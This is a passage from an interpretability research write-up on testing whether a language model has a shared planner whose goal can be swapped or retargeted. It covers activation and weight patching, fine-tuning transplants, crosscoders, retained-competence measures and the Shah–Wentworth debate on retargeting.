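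transfer = (cross-task − control) / (same-task − control) = (71 − 6) / (86 − 6) = 0.81

Goals from task W therefore have 81 per cent of the effect of goals from task M. With 200 runs for each kind of donor, the score's standard error is about 0.05. The score is unreliable when the swap barely works within task M. If same-task donors redirected only 15 per cent of runs, task W donors 12 per cent and control donors 6 per cent, the score would still be 0.67, even though the patch had changed few answers.

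A stricter control would patch in activations from a question about which material is blue. If this patch redirected task M as often as the planning donor did, the site would hold whatever the network has to find, not specifically the goal of a plan.

### Blocking the shared components

Two separate planners can respond to the same goal signal. The network might use the same attention heads to find the blue end in both tasks, much as Llama-70B finds the fruit in a list, and then use a different planner in each. The swap would still redirect task M, so researchers need to repeat the swap with the shared components ablated.

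Replacing these components with their averages is a poor choice here because a network without its planner would pick branches at random, and with three branches, about a third of its picks would fit the copied goal by chance. A better method removes only the components' response to the patch. Researchers first run task M without the patch and save the outputs of the shared components. They then run it again with the goal from task W inserted, holding those components at their saved values and letting the rest of the network change.

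If holding the shared components fixed lowers the redirection from 71 to 12 per cent, as in the table, most of the effect passes through them. Holding random sets of heads fixed instead, with the same number in each layer, should leave the redirection close to 71 per cent. If holding the shared components fixed doesn't lower the redirection, other components must be using the copied goal to choose the road, which points to separate planners that receive a common goal signal. In that case, holding the M-only heads fixed should stop the redirection.

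The set should contain only components that come after the goal site and that the control tasks don't need. If it included the late heads that write the town's name, holding them fixed would block the redirection no matter which planner chose the road.

The shared components might still only find the blue end while other components do the planning, so the result is more convincing if the shared components also pass the depth test. The swap measures only the first step, so it doesn't show whether the network plans as well for a copied goal as for its own.

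### Conditions copied between list tasks

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their study of filter heads. They used six list tasks: picking an item of a given kind, picking it from lettered options, picking the first or the last such item, counting such items, and saying whether there are any. They copied the condition from one task into another. For example, if the condition from "find the fruit" is copied into a "count the vehicles" task, the model should count the fruits instead.

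They first tested whether the heads found on one task worked on the others. They scored each set of heads by how often the model gave the answer that fitted the copied condition. Among the four picking tasks, heads found on one task generally scored at least 0.7 on the others, except for those found with lettered options. The copied conditions mostly transferred almost as well, except for those from the tasks about the first and last item. So a condition could often work even when the answer was a letter instead of an item's name, much as a goal from task W would have to work when the answer is a town.

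Heads found on the picking tasks failed on counting, while heads found on counting partly worked on the picking tasks. The ablation results help to explain this. Without the heads found for each task, the model still counted correctly in 89.8 per cent of the cases it had previously got right, and still detected whether an item was present in 98.6 per cent. It apparently had other ways to do these tasks. If a goal swap from task W to task M failed and ablation gave a similar result, that would suggest that at least one of the tasks doesn't depend on the shared components.

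The researchers used a second intervention to test how the copied condition works. A head matches its query state against the key states at earlier positions. After copying the query state for "fruit", the researchers swapped the key states of the fruit and an unrelated item in the new list. The model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78 per cent). A similar test in task M could swap the key states of the blue and red towns. If the planner finds its goal by the same kind of matching, the network should then move towards the red town.

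Another result shows why copying in one direction is not enough. When the question came before the list, the filter heads had little influence on the answer, and copying their query states between two such prompts had almost no effect. Yet copying them from one of these prompts into a prompt with the question at the end scored 0.398. The question-first run contained a condition that the model could use in the other prompt, even though its answer in the original run depended on it very little. Similarly, a successful swap from task W to task M wouldn't show that the model uses the copied goal in task W. The search within task W provides some evidence that it does, but researchers should also repeat the whole experiment from task M to task W.

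### Reasoning copied between questions

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) also copied activations between different problems in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 arithmetic word problems. The model answered at once in the recipient run, but in the donor run it first wrote out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. They copied the outputs of attention heads at the words of this reasoning into the position just after "The answer is" in the recipient run.

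Copying activations from one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the researchers chose up to three heads for each part of speech in the reasoning, such as nouns or numbers, and copied activations from all of them together. They measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token were from those it gave after reasoning about the same problem. This distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero for identical probabilities and can't exceed 0.693. It averaged 0.387 without a patch, 0.242 with activations from reasoning about the same problem, and 0.259 with activations from another problem. Activations from another problem therefore reduced the distance 88 per cent as much as activations from the same problem.

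A second measure gave a less favourable result. The researchers measured the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, and how much of the gain in that lead from written reasoning the patch recovered. The patch recovered a share of 0.178 with donors from the same problem and 0.096 with donors from another problem, or 54 per cent as much.

This shows that some of the information in the patch is not specific to one problem, but the patch is not a goal swap. It counted as successful if it moved the model towards the output it would have given after reasoning about the recipient problem. No one predicted that a donor problem with the answer 12 would make the model answer 12. The transferred activations might carry a step of the calculation, or only a general tendency to answer as the model does after written reasoning. In one case, activations from incorrect reasoning about a subtraction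 problem brought the model closer to its usual output on an addition problem (0.186) than reasoning about the addition problem itself did (0.405).

Dura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each problem, using the same measure they then used to score the combined patch, so selection alone should produce some improvement. Random activations that also went through selection didn't reproduce the gains. But the researchers had only one random activation per head to choose from, compared with several real donor activations, one for each part of speech. Random activations are also unlike anything the network normally produces. Real activations from a text without arithmetic would be a stricter control.

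Zero ablation gave mixed results. The intact model solved 66 per cent of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. It solved 9 per cent after the researchers removed the heads selected with donors from other problems, and 12 per cent after they removed those selected with random activations, a difference of one problem in 32. The difference was larger when they selected heads by the second measure (6 against 28 per cent).

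### When the patch carries the answer

Even when the answer formats differ, a patch may carry the correct reaction's position in the list. If the links are listed in random order, that position will differ from the predicted road's in most runs, but the two will still match in some.

Sen Sharma and colleagues checked for this by tracking the item whose position in the new list matched the correct answer's position in the donor list. Copying the residual stream in the middle layers made this item more likely, but had a larger effect on the item that met the copied condition. In their main experiments, they also averaged the query states over versions of the donor prompt with the matching item in different positions, which slightly improved the results. Researchers working on tasks M and W could do the same, and count how often the network names the road with the same list position as the correct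 reaction.

Researchers could also use a donor run that has no answer to copy. When the donor list contained no item that met the condition, the copied query states still scored 0.80, compared with 0.863 in the standard experiment. In task W, researchers could remove a reaction so that no sequence leads to the blue material. If the patch still sends task M towards the blue town, it can't have copied a valid first step.

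### When the recipient can't use the activation

An activation from task W contains more than a goal. It may also encode that the prompt is about materials and that the answer should be a number. Task M never produces this combination, so the patch may disrupt the network. To measure this disruption, researchers can use a donor whose goal matches the recipient's. Copying the goal "green" into a run that already has the goal "green" should change nothing, so if accuracy falls from 93 to 60 per cent, the patch does damage unrelated to redirecting the network.

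Researchers can avoid much of this by copying only the difference between two goals:

a′ = a_M + (a_W,blue − a_W,green)

Here a_M is the activation in a task M run whose goal is green, and a_W,blue and a_W,green are averages over many task W runs with those goals. Anything the task W prompts all share cancels out. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for the goal and the second for the kind of prompt. If a_M is (1, 2), a_W,blue is (5, 9) and a_W,green is (1, 9), then a′ is (5, 2). The goal has changed to blue, but the network still represents the prompt as one about towns. Copying the whole activation would have given (5, 9).

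A representation of the task itself may be one of the things that cancel out. *Function vectors in large language models* (Todd et al., 2024) describes attention heads that encode such a representation, called a function vector, which can be transferred from one context to another. Copying the function vector from task W might make the network answer a route problem with a reaction number. A goal swap must change only the network's goal, not the task.

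Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether their filter heads were the same as these function-vector heads. They copied query states from equal numbers of each kind. The function-vector heads scored 0.002 and the filter heads 0.863, so the two kinds have different functions. Heads known for copying concepts scored only 0.080, even though they raised the logit of the predicted item by an average of 5.23. Because a large change in logits may leave the answer unchanged, both measures are worth reporting.

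The two tasks may also use goals at different times. If the destination comes before the roads, the network can mark useful roads as it reads them, as Llama-70B did with list items, and a goal patched in at the end of the prompt will come too late. Removing the marks from the list items lowered accuracy to 46 per cent when the question came first, but only to 96 per cent when it came last. The goal should therefore come after the links in both tasks.

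Finally, the network may encode positions or goals differently in each task. The same planner might receive the blue end as one pattern of activity in task M and as another in task W because the first stage of processing differs. Copying activations directly between the tasks would then fail, and researchers would have to work out how the two codes correspond.

### Learning an alignment and freezing it

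An alignment specifies which part of an activation stands for which variable, such as the goal. It may be a single neuron, but it may also be a pattern spread over many. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find such patterns. For tasks M and W, researchers could train a projection S, which picks out a few directions in an activation, and replace only what lies along those directions:

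a′ = a_M + S(a_W − a_M)

Researchers would train S on pairs of runs from task W, so that swapping this part of the activation changes the answer to suit the donor run's goal. They would then freeze S and use it in task M.

Researchers can use the frozen projection to swap goals between two runs of task M, which tests whether the network stores the goal along the same directions as in task W. They can also copy a goal from task W into a run of task M to test whether the values along those directions mean the same thing in both tasks. The swap within task M might work while the copy from task W fails, for example if the value that stands for blue in one task stands for red in the other.

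Researchers could instead train a translation between the two tasks on examples from both, but a flexible translation can fit almost anything. A linear map between activations of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million adjustable values. It can send up to 4,096 linearly independent training activations to any targets, even if the researchers have paired the goals at random. A perfect fit on those examples is therefore no evidence of a shared code. A nonlinear translation could even compute the route itself and pass the network a finished answer.

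Researchers can guard against this by testing the translation on goals held out of training, and by training a second translation on randomly paired goals for comparison. They should also keep the number of directions small. Freezing an alignment learned only on task W is even stricter, because the answers in task M cannot influence it.

There may be more than one perfect alignment. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. A network might do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

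The researchers tried different alignments between the steps of these two algorithms and groups of neurons. They then changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. The outputs matched perfectly for 159 alignments, including at least one for each algorithm. The swaps therefore couldn't establish which algorithm the network used, or where in the network it ran.

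As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way. But a goal swap in a language model tests far fewer of the possible interventions, so it can rule out fewer alternatives.

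Using more than one task may reduce the ambiguity. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. They did not check whether an alignment found for one function also worked for another, which a frozen alignment would have to do.

A learned alignment may also redirect the network by activating a dormant pathway that it doesn't normally use, a concern raised by Makelov and colleagues. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found by distributed alignment search can still predict and control what the network does. That may be enough for someone who only wants to redirect a network, but a claim that tasks M and W share a planner needs evidence about the path the network normally uses. Researchers should therefore check that activations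 along the frozen directions differ between blue and green goals in unpatched runs of task M, and that holding the shared components fixed still blocks the redirection.

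## Comparing a model before and after it learns a new goal

A goal swap changes a network's goal for a single run, while further training can change it permanently. Suppose a network has learned to find routes to a named town (task M), and researchers then train it to head for the town with a harbour, whatever destination the prompt names. If the network has a planner with a goal input, the simplest change is to give that input the harbour town instead of the named town. Training should then mostly change the components that supply the goal, and the planner should keep working as before.

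This prediction holds only for a goal that the old planner can already handle. If a map has several harbours and the network must find the nearest, it has to compare distances, which it never had to do when the goal was a single named town. Training might then change the planner itself, even if the planner has a goal input. Each map should therefore have only one harbour at first.

An intact planner doesn't show that tasks M and W share it, because the training would also leave a separate planner for materials unchanged. To test for sharing, researchers could add training that forces the planner to change, such as practice on routes two steps longer than the network can manage. If the network then also solves longer problems in task W, without getting better at control tasks with equally long lists, the two tasks probably share a planner. If each task has its own copy of the planner, only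 task M should improve.

### Transplanting the most-changed weights

Further training of an already trained network, known as fine-tuning, produces a second network with the same architecture. Every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can rank the weights by how far they moved, copy the top few into the old network, and test whether it takes up the new behaviour. The score

recovery = (transplant − before) / (after − before)

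is 0 if the transplant has no effect and 1 if the old network does as well as the new one.

A 2025 post, *Searching for Goals*, describes such an experiment in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author hoped this structure would encourage an agent to reason over many steps towards different goals. The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) over a billion steps.

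The author first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. But baseline probes trained on the raw observation were also accurate, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

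Changing the weights worked better. The author fine-tuned the agent separately on 12 rewards, for 50 million steps each. Four were only for killing one kind of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), two for making torches or arrows, four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Transplanting the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights (0.01 to 1 per cent of the total) into the original agent made it do as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning included a strong penalty on weight changes, which probably helped to concentrate them, so ordinary fine-tuning might require transplanting more weights.

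Another experiment transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. In most cases, the agent then pursued both goals.

If the agent had a planner with a goal input, small transplants should be able to redirect it, as they did. The author nevertheless concluded that the agent has goal-specific reflexes and no common planner, while calling the evidence on goal-related weights inconclusive. On this reading, training on coal strengthens responses that already help to gather coal. Each small set of weights belonged to one goal, so it is unclear how the method could point the agent at an arbitrary new one. The combined transplants fit this reading fairly well, because two sets of reflexes can work side by side, whereas a planner with a single goal input would have to switch between goals.

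### What overlap among changed weights can mean

The author also compared the 25,000 most-changed weights (0.5 per cent) for each pair of rewards. Two random sets of this size would share 25,000 × 25,000 / 5,000,000 = 125 weights on average, or 0.5 per cent of each set. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped substantially, and the author points out that both goals require exploration, survival and combat. Five runs with the same reward but different random seeds also shared many of their most-changed weights. Five random sets would have 5,000,000 × 0.005⁵, or about 0.00002, weights in common on average.

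Random choice is too weak a baseline, however, because some weights tend to change whatever a network is learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model twice with different random seeds. About 61 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37 per cent expected by chance. When two runs differed in seed, training data and algorithm, the weights that changed in both made up 59 per cent of those changed in one run and 33 per cent of those changed in the other, against 23 and 13 per cent expected by chance.

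*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of weights that changed had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The researchers attribute the extra overlap to the structure of the original model. When they rotated its weights without changing what it computed, the extra overlap disappeared.

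A better baseline for tasks M and W is their overlap with unrelated training, such as teaching the network to answer in capital letters. The Craftax study has no such baseline. Some weights may tend to change whatever the training, but that would raise the overlap for every pair of goals, so it doesn't easily explain why pairs that require similar skills overlapped more.

Overlap can have several explanations even when it is well above a good baseline. Suppose researchers train the network to head for the harbour in task M and, separately, to aim for the one soluble material in task W, and largely the same weights change. Both kinds of training may have changed a shared goal input, a shared planner, or only the components that process labels such as "harbour" and "soluble" in the prompt.

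Researchers can tell these apart by transplanting the weights in groups, based on the goal site and the planning components they found in earlier tests. The invented figures below show how often the network heads for the harbour when the prompt names another town.

| Network | If training changed only the goal input | If training retuned the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 4% |
| After training | 90% | 90% |
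| Before, with new weights in the components that supply the goal | 83% | 10% |
| Before, with new weights in the planner | 6% | 76% |
| After, with the planner's old weights put back | 86% | 12% |

In the first case, using the new weights in the components that supply the goal gives a recovery of (83 − 4) / (90 − 4), or 0.92. The last row is the most direct test of whether the old planner still works, because the rest of the network has already adapted to the new goal. If training changed the goal input and the planner in ways that depend on each other, the two groups of weights might work only together.

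Counting the changed weights inside the planner can't replace these transplants. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of almost every weight matrix, so some of the planner's weights will probably change even if its function doesn't. A weight that looks unchanged may also have received updates that were lost to rounding, because developers often store language models in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. When Zhu and colleagues made each update larger by raising the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed too.

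The count also depends on how familiar the training data is to the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on answers sampled from the model itself left about 91 per cent of one model's weights unchanged, while training on less familiar answers left about 7 per cent of another model's weights unchanged. Training for the harbour and soluble-material goals should therefore use the same method, and the original network should be about equally likely to produce the answers for each goal.

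### Finding where the difference begins

Researchers can also give both networks the same prompt and copy one component's output from the new network into the old one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, in a study of how language models track entities. Three fine-tuned versions still contained the original model's circuit, which did the same job, but they also used some additional components. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell from one task whether this was typical.

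In the harbour example, the goal site is the most informative place to patch. If copying the new network's activation at that site into the old network makes the old network head for the harbour, the old planner can use the new goal, because all the weights after that site are still the old network's.

Patches inside the planner are harder to interpret. After the harbour training, the planner computes a route to the harbour, so its activations differ from those in the old network even if none of its weights have changed. Copying these activations into the old network could redirect it to the harbour and wrongly suggest that training had changed the planner.

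Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this problem by copying a component's weights instead of its activations. They compared language models before and after training to follow instructions. For an instruction such as to answer in capitals, they first calculated the average difference it made to the tuned model's residual stream. They then measured how closely a model's activations lined up with this direction, a quantity we can call F. The effect of a component c is

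E(c) = average of [F(old model with c's new weights) − F(old model)] / [F(new model) − F(old model)]

If F is 0.2 in the old model, 0.8 in the new one and 0.35 after the transplant, then E(c) is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25.

The two kinds of patching identified different components. When the task was to answer in capitals, activation patching mainly found attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching found more neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the middle heads severely damaged the behaviour, but inserting only those heads into the old model produced little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that the early neurons produce the instruction signal, the middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons carry out the instruction. An intact planner should resemble the middle heads. The new behaviour would depend on it, but its new weights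 alone would produce little of that behaviour.

The researchers studied six instructions: avoid commas, add a title, write several sections, use quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and answer in capitals. The same division of labour appeared in all six, but the most important heads and neurons had only limited overlap. The researchers also transplanted the 2,000 most important early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction they had selected the neurons for, with some recovery on the others.

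These models therefore have a common organisation with partly task-specific parts. A similar result for tasks M and W would lie between a shared planner and copied planners, so researchers would have to report how much of the planner the tasks share. The six instructions require no planning, though. Sun and colleagues also chose them because the directions they found for the other instructions in the same benchmark were too weak to use, so the six aren't a random selection.

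Testing every neuron is also slow. On three graphics cards, it took about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model, while a gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by only 49 per cent in that model, compared with 80 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter model. The estimate can suggest candidates, but researchers should confirm them with real transplants.

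### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can also be compared with their base models. Two studies from 2025 examine how far reasoning training builds new mechanisms and how far it redirects those the base model already has. The same question about old mechanisms applies when a model learns a new goal, although neither study concerns a new goal.

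*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought and tries another. The reasoning model they used had been trained on text written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). They ran its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on text the reasoning model had written. They then averaged the base model's activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space.

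A direction calculated from the base model reliably made the reasoning model backtrack when added to the reasoning model's activations. It worked about as well as a direction calculated from the reasoning model itself. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not simply promote words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract.

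The representation was there before training, but only the trained model responds to it by backtracking. This is almost the reverse of the harbour prediction, in which training gives the planner a new signal that it could already respond to. Researchers could run the same experiment on routes by looking for a harbour direction in the old network and adding it at the goal site in both networks. If the old network then headed for the harbour, training only needed to connect an existing concept to the goal input. If only the new network did so, training must have changed how later components respond.

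Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction they identified was also often active when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive when it did, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, and for each category learned a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The base model generated the answer while the reasoning model ran in parallel. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

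The results depended on how the reasoning model had learned. For four reasoning models made by training the base model with reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered an average of 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. For five models that had learned from written examples of reasoning, one of which also had reinforcement learning, it recovered about 11 per cent. On a set of school problems, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved 69.5 per cent, the hybrid solved 95.5 per cent, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 97.2 per cent.

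Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation changes the steps themselves. The hybrid recovered almost nothing for some models, including Ward's distilled model. That fits the finding that its base model has the backtracking direction but doesn't backtrack in response to it.

The hybrid still relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines when to intervene and supplied the training signal for the vectors. Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning suggest that the vectors themselves matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap, adding a vector for a random category recovered 20 to 28 per cent, and adding random vectors made the base model worse. The low figure for distilled models is less conclusive, because the search may have missed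 vectors that would have worked.

The training method could therefore affect the result of the harbour experiment. Training on routes written by another model might rebuild a planner that reinforcement learning would have left unchanged. If researchers used only one method and found that the planner had changed, they couldn't conclude that the old planner couldn't have worked with the new goal.

### Features that only seem new

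A crosscoder compares the learned features of two models. It is an auxiliary network that receives the activations of both and learns a single dictionary of features for them. For an input x, feature j has one strength, fⱼ(x), but a separate vector for each model:

h_before(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,before + b_before

h_after(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,after + b_after

Here h is a model's activation, d is the vector that the feature adds to it, and b is a constant. The training favours explanations that use few features at a time. If a feature's vector has length zero in the old model, the feature appears to be new. The usual measure is

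Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ,after‖ − ‖dⱼ,before‖) / max(‖dⱼ,after‖, ‖dⱼ,before‖)]

The score is 0 for a feature found only in the old model, 0.5 for a feature with equal length in both models, and 1 for a feature found only in the new model. For example, a feature with length 1 before and 4 after has a score of ½ × (1 + 3/4) = 0.875.

If the harbour training only gives the planner a new goal, the planner should keep its features, and any new or stronger features should appear mainly where the network sets the goal. But a crosscoder can report false differences. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them failed a check that they were absent from the base model.

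Standard crosscoder training penalises the length of the vectors, which causes two kinds of error. If a feature is weaker in the old model, the penalty can shrink its vector there to zero, even though the old model uses the feature. The crosscoder may also describe one concept with different features in the two models, so that it looks new in one of them. A harbour feature that the old model already had could seem to come from training on the new goal.

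To check for this, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature would best explain each model's activations. A genuinely new feature should explain almost nothing in the old model, so the ratio of the old model's amount to the new model's should be close to zero. They also trained a crosscoder that replaces the penalty on length with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of texts. Most of the features it identified as new passed the check.

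Even then, Minder and colleagues could not tell a newly learned concept from an old one that had become active in different situations. This is a serious limitation here, because the prediction is that an old concept, the harbour, takes on a new role as a goal. The crosscoders also left some of the activations unexplained. Over whole responses, this remainder accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the two models as the features did.

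A crosscoder can also miss a real change. It tends to use its dictionary for features that both models have, because these explain most of the activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard method overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for shared features, which must have the same vector in both models, and leaving the rest free to describe the differences.

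That remedy may not be enough for a change as narrow as a single new goal. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour. Reserving features for what the models share revealed the relevant change in six of them. The version that keeps a fixed number of active features, which had avoided most of the false differences in Gemma, succeeded in only four or five, depending on its settings. A new method that also trains part of the dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations succeeded in all ten, although the researchers who developed it ran this comparison themselves.

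If a crosscoder finds no new features in the planner after the harbour training, it may have missed some. To check its sensitivity, researchers could retune the planner in another copy of the network, for example by training only the planner's weights on the harbour goal, and test whether the crosscoder detects the change.

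## Whether the goal is a separate input

Harbour training would leave the planner unchanged only if the planner gets its goal from elsewhere in the network, but a shared planner doesn't have to work that way. A planner is reused if two tasks depend on it, and separable if researchers can change its goal without changing anything else. A network can have either property without the other.

| | The goal is separable | The goal is not separable |
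|---|---|---|
| One planner for both tasks | The same components plan on maps and with materials, and read the goal colour from one place. | A network has only ever had to reach the blue end. The same components plan in both tasks, but their weights always lead to blue. |
| A planner for each task | The two planners have no components in common, but both read the goal colour from the same place. | One set of components always finds the way to the harbour, and another always finds how to make the soluble material. |

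Circuit overlap and ablation can't distinguish the two cells in the top row, because the same components matter in both tasks either way. A swap can fail even when the weights only partly fix the goal. If dozens of components each push the plan slightly towards blue, editing any one of them will change little.

A clean goal signal can also be misleading. Suppose one activation takes a different value for each of three goals, blue, green and red, and each value switches on a separate routine for reaching that goal. Swapping the value would redirect the network perfectly, even though no planner takes the goal as an input. A developer could not use the signal to set a fourth goal, because the network has no routine for it.

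### Four tests

If the goal is a separate input, one site in the network should carry it. Editing that site should change the goal the network pursues, and holding the site fixed should keep the goal the same even when the prompt names a different one. Without the second check, researchers might miss other sites that also carry the goal. The site can be a group of attention heads or a direction in activation space, as long as researchers choose it before the test.

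The edit should also have the same effect in every situation. Changing blue to green should send the network to the green end on any map, from any start and with any wording, in both task M and task W. An average success rate of 80 per cent might mean that the edit works fairly well everywhere, or that it always works on four kinds of map and never on a fifth, so researchers should report the rate for the worst group as well as the average.

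The network should then reach the new goal as well as it would if someone had asked for it. A correct first move isn't enough, because the network might start towards green and then fail to get there. Some problems should include a blocked road, so that the network has to find another route.

Finally, the swap should work for goals the network never had in that domain. Researchers could teach a network an invented label, such as "vennic", as a goal for materials only. On maps, the label would describe towns but never be a destination. If the network has a shared planner with a goal input, copying the "vennic" goal from task W into task M should make the network plan a route to the vennic town. A selector would have no map routine for that label. This test needs a network whose training the researchers control, since nobody can list every goal in a large language model's training data.

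### Retained competence

The competence test needs a number. Retained competence is the gain from an internal swap divided by the gain from asking for the same goal through the input:

retained competence = (swap − baseline) / (request − baseline)

Each term is the share of problems on which the network writes a complete, valid route to the new goal. In the baseline, the prompt asks for the old goal and researchers edit nothing. In the swap, they keep the same prompt but edit the goal site. In the request, the prompt asks for the new goal. This ratio compares an edit with an ordinary instruction, whereas the transfer score for goal swaps compares two kinds of donor run.

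The figures below are invented.

| Length of route | Baseline | Swap | Request | Retained competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4% | 93% | 97% | 0.96 |
| Four steps | 5% | 61% | 85% | 0.70 |
| Six steps | 5% | 16% | 60% | 0.20 |

At four steps, the calculation is (61 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05 if there are 200 problems in each condition. Reporting only the average over the three lengths, 0.62, would hide that the swap almost always works on short routes and rarely works on long ones. The decline might mean that the planner depends on shortcuts it learned for the old goal, or that the edit's effect fades as the network writes. Repeating the edit at every step would help distinguish these explanations.

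When the network often fails to reach a requested goal, the ratio is hard to interpret and the three success rates are more informative. If the network reached the vennic town on 12 per cent of requests and after 40 per cent of swaps, with a baseline of 5 per cent, retained competence would be 5. The planner could evidently pursue the goal, but the network rarely passed it from the prompt to the planner.

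### Heuristics tied to the goal

Rohin Shah's objection to retargeting, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, gives a reason to expect competence to fall after a goal swap. He pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. If only the standard for choosing among them changed, the model would still generate candidates for the old goal.

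A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, shows the problem. It next explores the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = c(n) + h(n, g)

where c(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n, g) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to the goal g. Suppose a western and an eastern town are each one hour from the start. The western town is about two hours from the new goal and the eastern town about six, so their scores are 3 and 7, and the search goes west. Now suppose that h still estimates the distance to the old goal, which is six hours from the western town and two from the eastern. The scores are reversed and the search goes east. On a small map it would still find the new goal eventually, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and might run out first.

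Shah concluded that retargeting such a search means changing both the goal and the heuristic, and he didn't see how anyone would change the heuristic. Researchers could test whether the heuristic still fits the old goal after a swap by measuring how well the network plans routes of different lengths, because an outdated heuristic should do the most harm on long routes with many dead ends. They could also give the towns coordinates and train a probe to extract the network's estimate of the remaining distance. After a swap, the estimate should fit the new goal if the heuristic takes the goal as an input, and the old goal if it doesn't.

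Wentworth replied that relaxing constraints, such as the walls of a maze, produces heuristics that work for many goals. He expected trained systems to contain general methods of this kind, along with some fixed heuristics for their environment. To test this with ablation, researchers could use one set of destinations to find the components that supply the distance estimate, remove those components, and compare the damage on that set with the damage on other destinations. If Wentworth is right, the damage should be about equal. If the heuristics are specific to particular goals, it should fall mainly on the destinations used to find the components.

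Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with highly specialised heuristics for winning. If someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, its estimates of who is likely to win would no longer guide the search, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new objective would probably take a separate learning process. Someone replied that systems this specialised would not be generally intelligent, and so would not pose most of the risk.

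Swapping the destination can't settle the Stockfish objection, because the new task is still to reach a place by a short route. The relevant measurement is retained competence on a different kind of objective, such as passing through as many towns as possible, where straight-line distance to a destination doesn't help. A network might score 0.9 for new destinations and close to zero for new kinds of objective, in which case Wentworth and the commenter would each be right about part of what it does.

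Shah and Wentworth also had different systems in mind. Shah pictured a single search with one permanent goal. Training could fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal, since the system would never need to pursue another. Wentworth pictured a system that formulates problems and passes them to a search subroutine. Shah then asked what it would mean to retarget that system. If developers could replace the part that formulates problems with one fixed goal and lose nothing, why wouldn't training have already replaced it with the goal of getting reward?

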